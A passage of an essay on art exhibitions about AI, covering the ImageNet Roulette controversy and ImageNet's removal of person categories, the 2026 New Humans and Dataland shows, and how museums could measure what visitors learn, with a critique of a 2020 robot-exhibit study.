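| 1 September 2018 | The ImageNet team starts a project on fairness, with money from the US National Science Foundation |
| January 2019 | The team disables downloads of the full database, leaving only a widely used subset |
| August 2019 | The team submits its paper for peer review |
| 12 September 2019 | *Training Humans* opens in Milan |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces the planned removal |
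| 30 January 2020 | The team presents the paper at a conference in Barcelona |

In the paper, Yang and colleagues explain how they chose what to remove. Twelve graduate students reviewed all 2,832 categories of people and marked 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. Of the remaining 1,239, only 158 described something easily visible in a picture. The team could not have done this work in the five days between the exhibition's opening and the announcement.

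The team had an obvious reason to say it had acted on its own, but other people noticed the January removal. Paglen told Barber he was surprised when much of the data vanished "without anybody saying anything". A graduate student in Canada who had asked for the data earlier in 2019 got no reply and assumed the website had technical trouble.

The artwork may still have affected the timing and tone of the announcement. The team published it before the paper was available, and stressed in the first paragraph that the listed researchers had conceived and carried out the work "solely" by themselves, which is an odd thing to stress unless somebody has suggested otherwise. The Art Newspaper (2019) points out that the statement never mentions the art project. Five months later, *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* (Sharlach, 2020), an article for Princeton's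 engineering school, credited *ImageNet Roulette* with having "brought increased attention" to the concerns. The artwork did make the problem better known, since few people outside the field had heard of ImageNet. As with *WarGames*, experts were already working on the problem when the public found out about it.

The work also made the labels look more influential than they were. Most researchers used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, only three of which were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Barber that about 15% of the supposedly non-person pictures contain people, and that a model might learn from these to link black people with basketball. Such a bias is more likely to reach real products, but it would make a less dramatic artwork than putting an insulting label on a visitor's face.

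Paglen had reservations about the removal. He argued that copies of the data probably survive on other computers, so taking down the official version mainly makes the problem harder to study. He has since taken down the online version of *ImageNet Roulette* too, and it now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries.

### New Humans and Dataland

The most prominent exhibitions of 2026 have a less worried tone. The New Museum in New York reopened in March, in a building twice its former size, with *New Humans: Memories of the Future*. Massimiliano Gioni curated the exhibition, which fills three floors with some 700 works about how technology changes people, from early twentieth-century collages to robots. New Museum (2026) announced more than 15 new commissions. The curators describe art as a form of "creative prognostication" in a text that Pace Gallery reproduces. This kind of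 prediction is looser than the forecasts in *AI 2027*, which give dates, and nobody can check it afterwards.

In *Me robot, you humane?*, a review for *Apollo* magazine, Ginsberg (2026) found the exhibition more excited than afraid. A "Hall of Robots" has a mechanical snake, a flying jellyfish and dozens of flickering televisions. The next gallery shows Albert Robida's nineteenth-century drawings of flying machines, which Ginsberg thinks were once satire but look merely enthusiastic in such bright surroundings. He has the same complaint about a video by Camille Henrot, which is supposed to criticise consumer society but makes a steaming iron as beautiful as rain on a window. The video is the best example in these exhibitions of spectacle overwhelming a warning. Ginsberg nevertheless thinks the lack of a single message is honest, because nobody knows how things will turn out.

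Budick (2026) wrote in a *Financial Times* review, *New York's New Museum reopens with a juggernaut show*, that the reopening felt like a spontaneous response to world events, including high-tech warfare. Some of the works deal with present harms. Steyerl's video *Mechanical Kurds* (2025) shows Kurdish workers who label objects in drone images for very low pay, through the same Amazon service that ImageNet's makers used. The Andy Warhol Foundation, which had supported *Uncanny Valley*, gave the New Museum $100,000 for the exhibition.

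Dataland, which opened in Los Angeles on 20 June 2026, does not present a threat model. The artist Refik Anadol and his co-founder Efsun Erkılıç call it the world's first museum of AI arts. Its first exhibition, *Machine Dreams: Rainforest*, surrounds visitors with moving images and sounds that an AI model generates from recordings of nature. According to Obrist, the exhibition closes on 31 January 2027. Michigan Public's *New museum dedicated to AI promises an ethical approach* (2026) reports that the museum was privately funded. In response to common complaints about AI art, Anadol says that he uses only data he has permission to use, and that generating the experience for one visitor takes about as much energy as charging a smartphone.

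The companies behind the technology are closely involved in the museum. According to Arup, the engineering firm that worked on the building, the founders created it in collaboration with Nvidia, Google Cloud, L'Oréal Luxe and others. Lane, a Google vice-president, writes in *Powering the world's first AI arts museum* that Google also supports a programme for visiting artists. Some critics say that frightening films advertise the industry, and that criticism is much easier to make of the museum, which makes its sponsors' products look beautiful without raising awkward questions about them. The museum may not persuade everybody, since Paskin (2026), in *Yes, I enjoyed LA's new AI Museum*, a review for a local news site, liked the visit but not the museum.

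None of these larger institutions has put on an exhibition about superintelligence or human extinction. Curators may think the idea fanciful, and sponsors from the technology industry may prefer less threatening subjects, such as rainforests. Such an exhibition would also have no relics to display, and Kim used paperclips instead.

### Finding out what visitors learned

Museums can measure an exhibition's effects in several ways. Staff can discreetly follow a sample of visitors and record where they stop and for how long. A work that people pass in five seconds cannot have taught them much, but a long stop may only mean that the work was fun or that there was a queue. Exit surveys ask visitors what they learned and felt, but people who have just enjoyed a free exhibition tend to be kind about it, and their answers do not show what they believed beforehand. To account for prior beliefs, evaluators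 can question some people on the way in and different people on the way out. Follow-up interviews weeks later show what visitors remember, but the people who agree to them are often the most interested.

Nobody seems to have published results of this kind for the Misalignment Museum, *Uncanny Valley*, *Training Humans*, *New Humans* or Dataland. American officials learned more about visitors to their 1955 atomic energy exhibition in Tokyo than anybody has learned about visitors to these five. Soares's talk at Harvard is the best-measured public event about AI risk, but the measurement had no control group.

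*Robots in the Danger Zone* (Robb, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) is the nearest thing to a proper study of an AI exhibition. It concerns robots that inspect offshore energy platforms, and describes a stand that five universities ran with public research money at the Royal Society's 2019 summer exhibition in London. Visitors drove small robots through tasks that imitated clearing hazardous waste or putting out a fire. The researchers wanted to inform people about robots and also to promote the use of robots for dangerous work.

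Staff with tablets gave a short quiz to 426 people aged about seven and over, some before they visited the stand and others after. Each person looked at a picture of one of four inspection jobs, chose a robot and a sensor for it, and rated how dangerous the job was for a human. They then rated how likely it was that a human would be doing the job in 10 to 15 years, and how likely it was that a robot would. Seven experts had answered the same questions to provide the marking scheme.

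The stand had no significant effect on knowledge. Visitors scored 0.63 out of 1 on the choice of robot and non-visitors scored 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance after adjusting for age. On the choice of sensor, visitors scored 0.75 and non-visitors 0.74. Robb and colleagues suspect that the quiz asked about things the stand had not taught. Visitors enjoyed the stand, and several praised it for being so hands-on.

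Opinions hardly moved either. The researchers found one effect, on expectations about one of the four jobs, reading a dial, but it is not reliable evidence. They asked several questions about each job, so a single significant result could easily be a fluke. The results section and the discussion also give opposite directions for the change among younger visitors. The summary says that the exhibit did not sway older people, yet the only averages given for this effect show people over 54 moving from 1.33 to 3.20 on a five-point scale.

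This evidence is thin, and a robot stand is a poor guide to a museum about extinction, but it shows that a few staff with tablets can question hundreds of visitors in a week. The Misalignment Museum could have run a better study, because visitors to its second run had to reserve a place. Kim could have randomly chosen half of them to answer a questionnaire before they went in and half to answer it afterwards, then emailed everybody a month later. She could usefully have asked whether they thought a real superintelligence would ever apologise. A commenter on the 2022 storyboard had already suggested a questionnaire at the exit.
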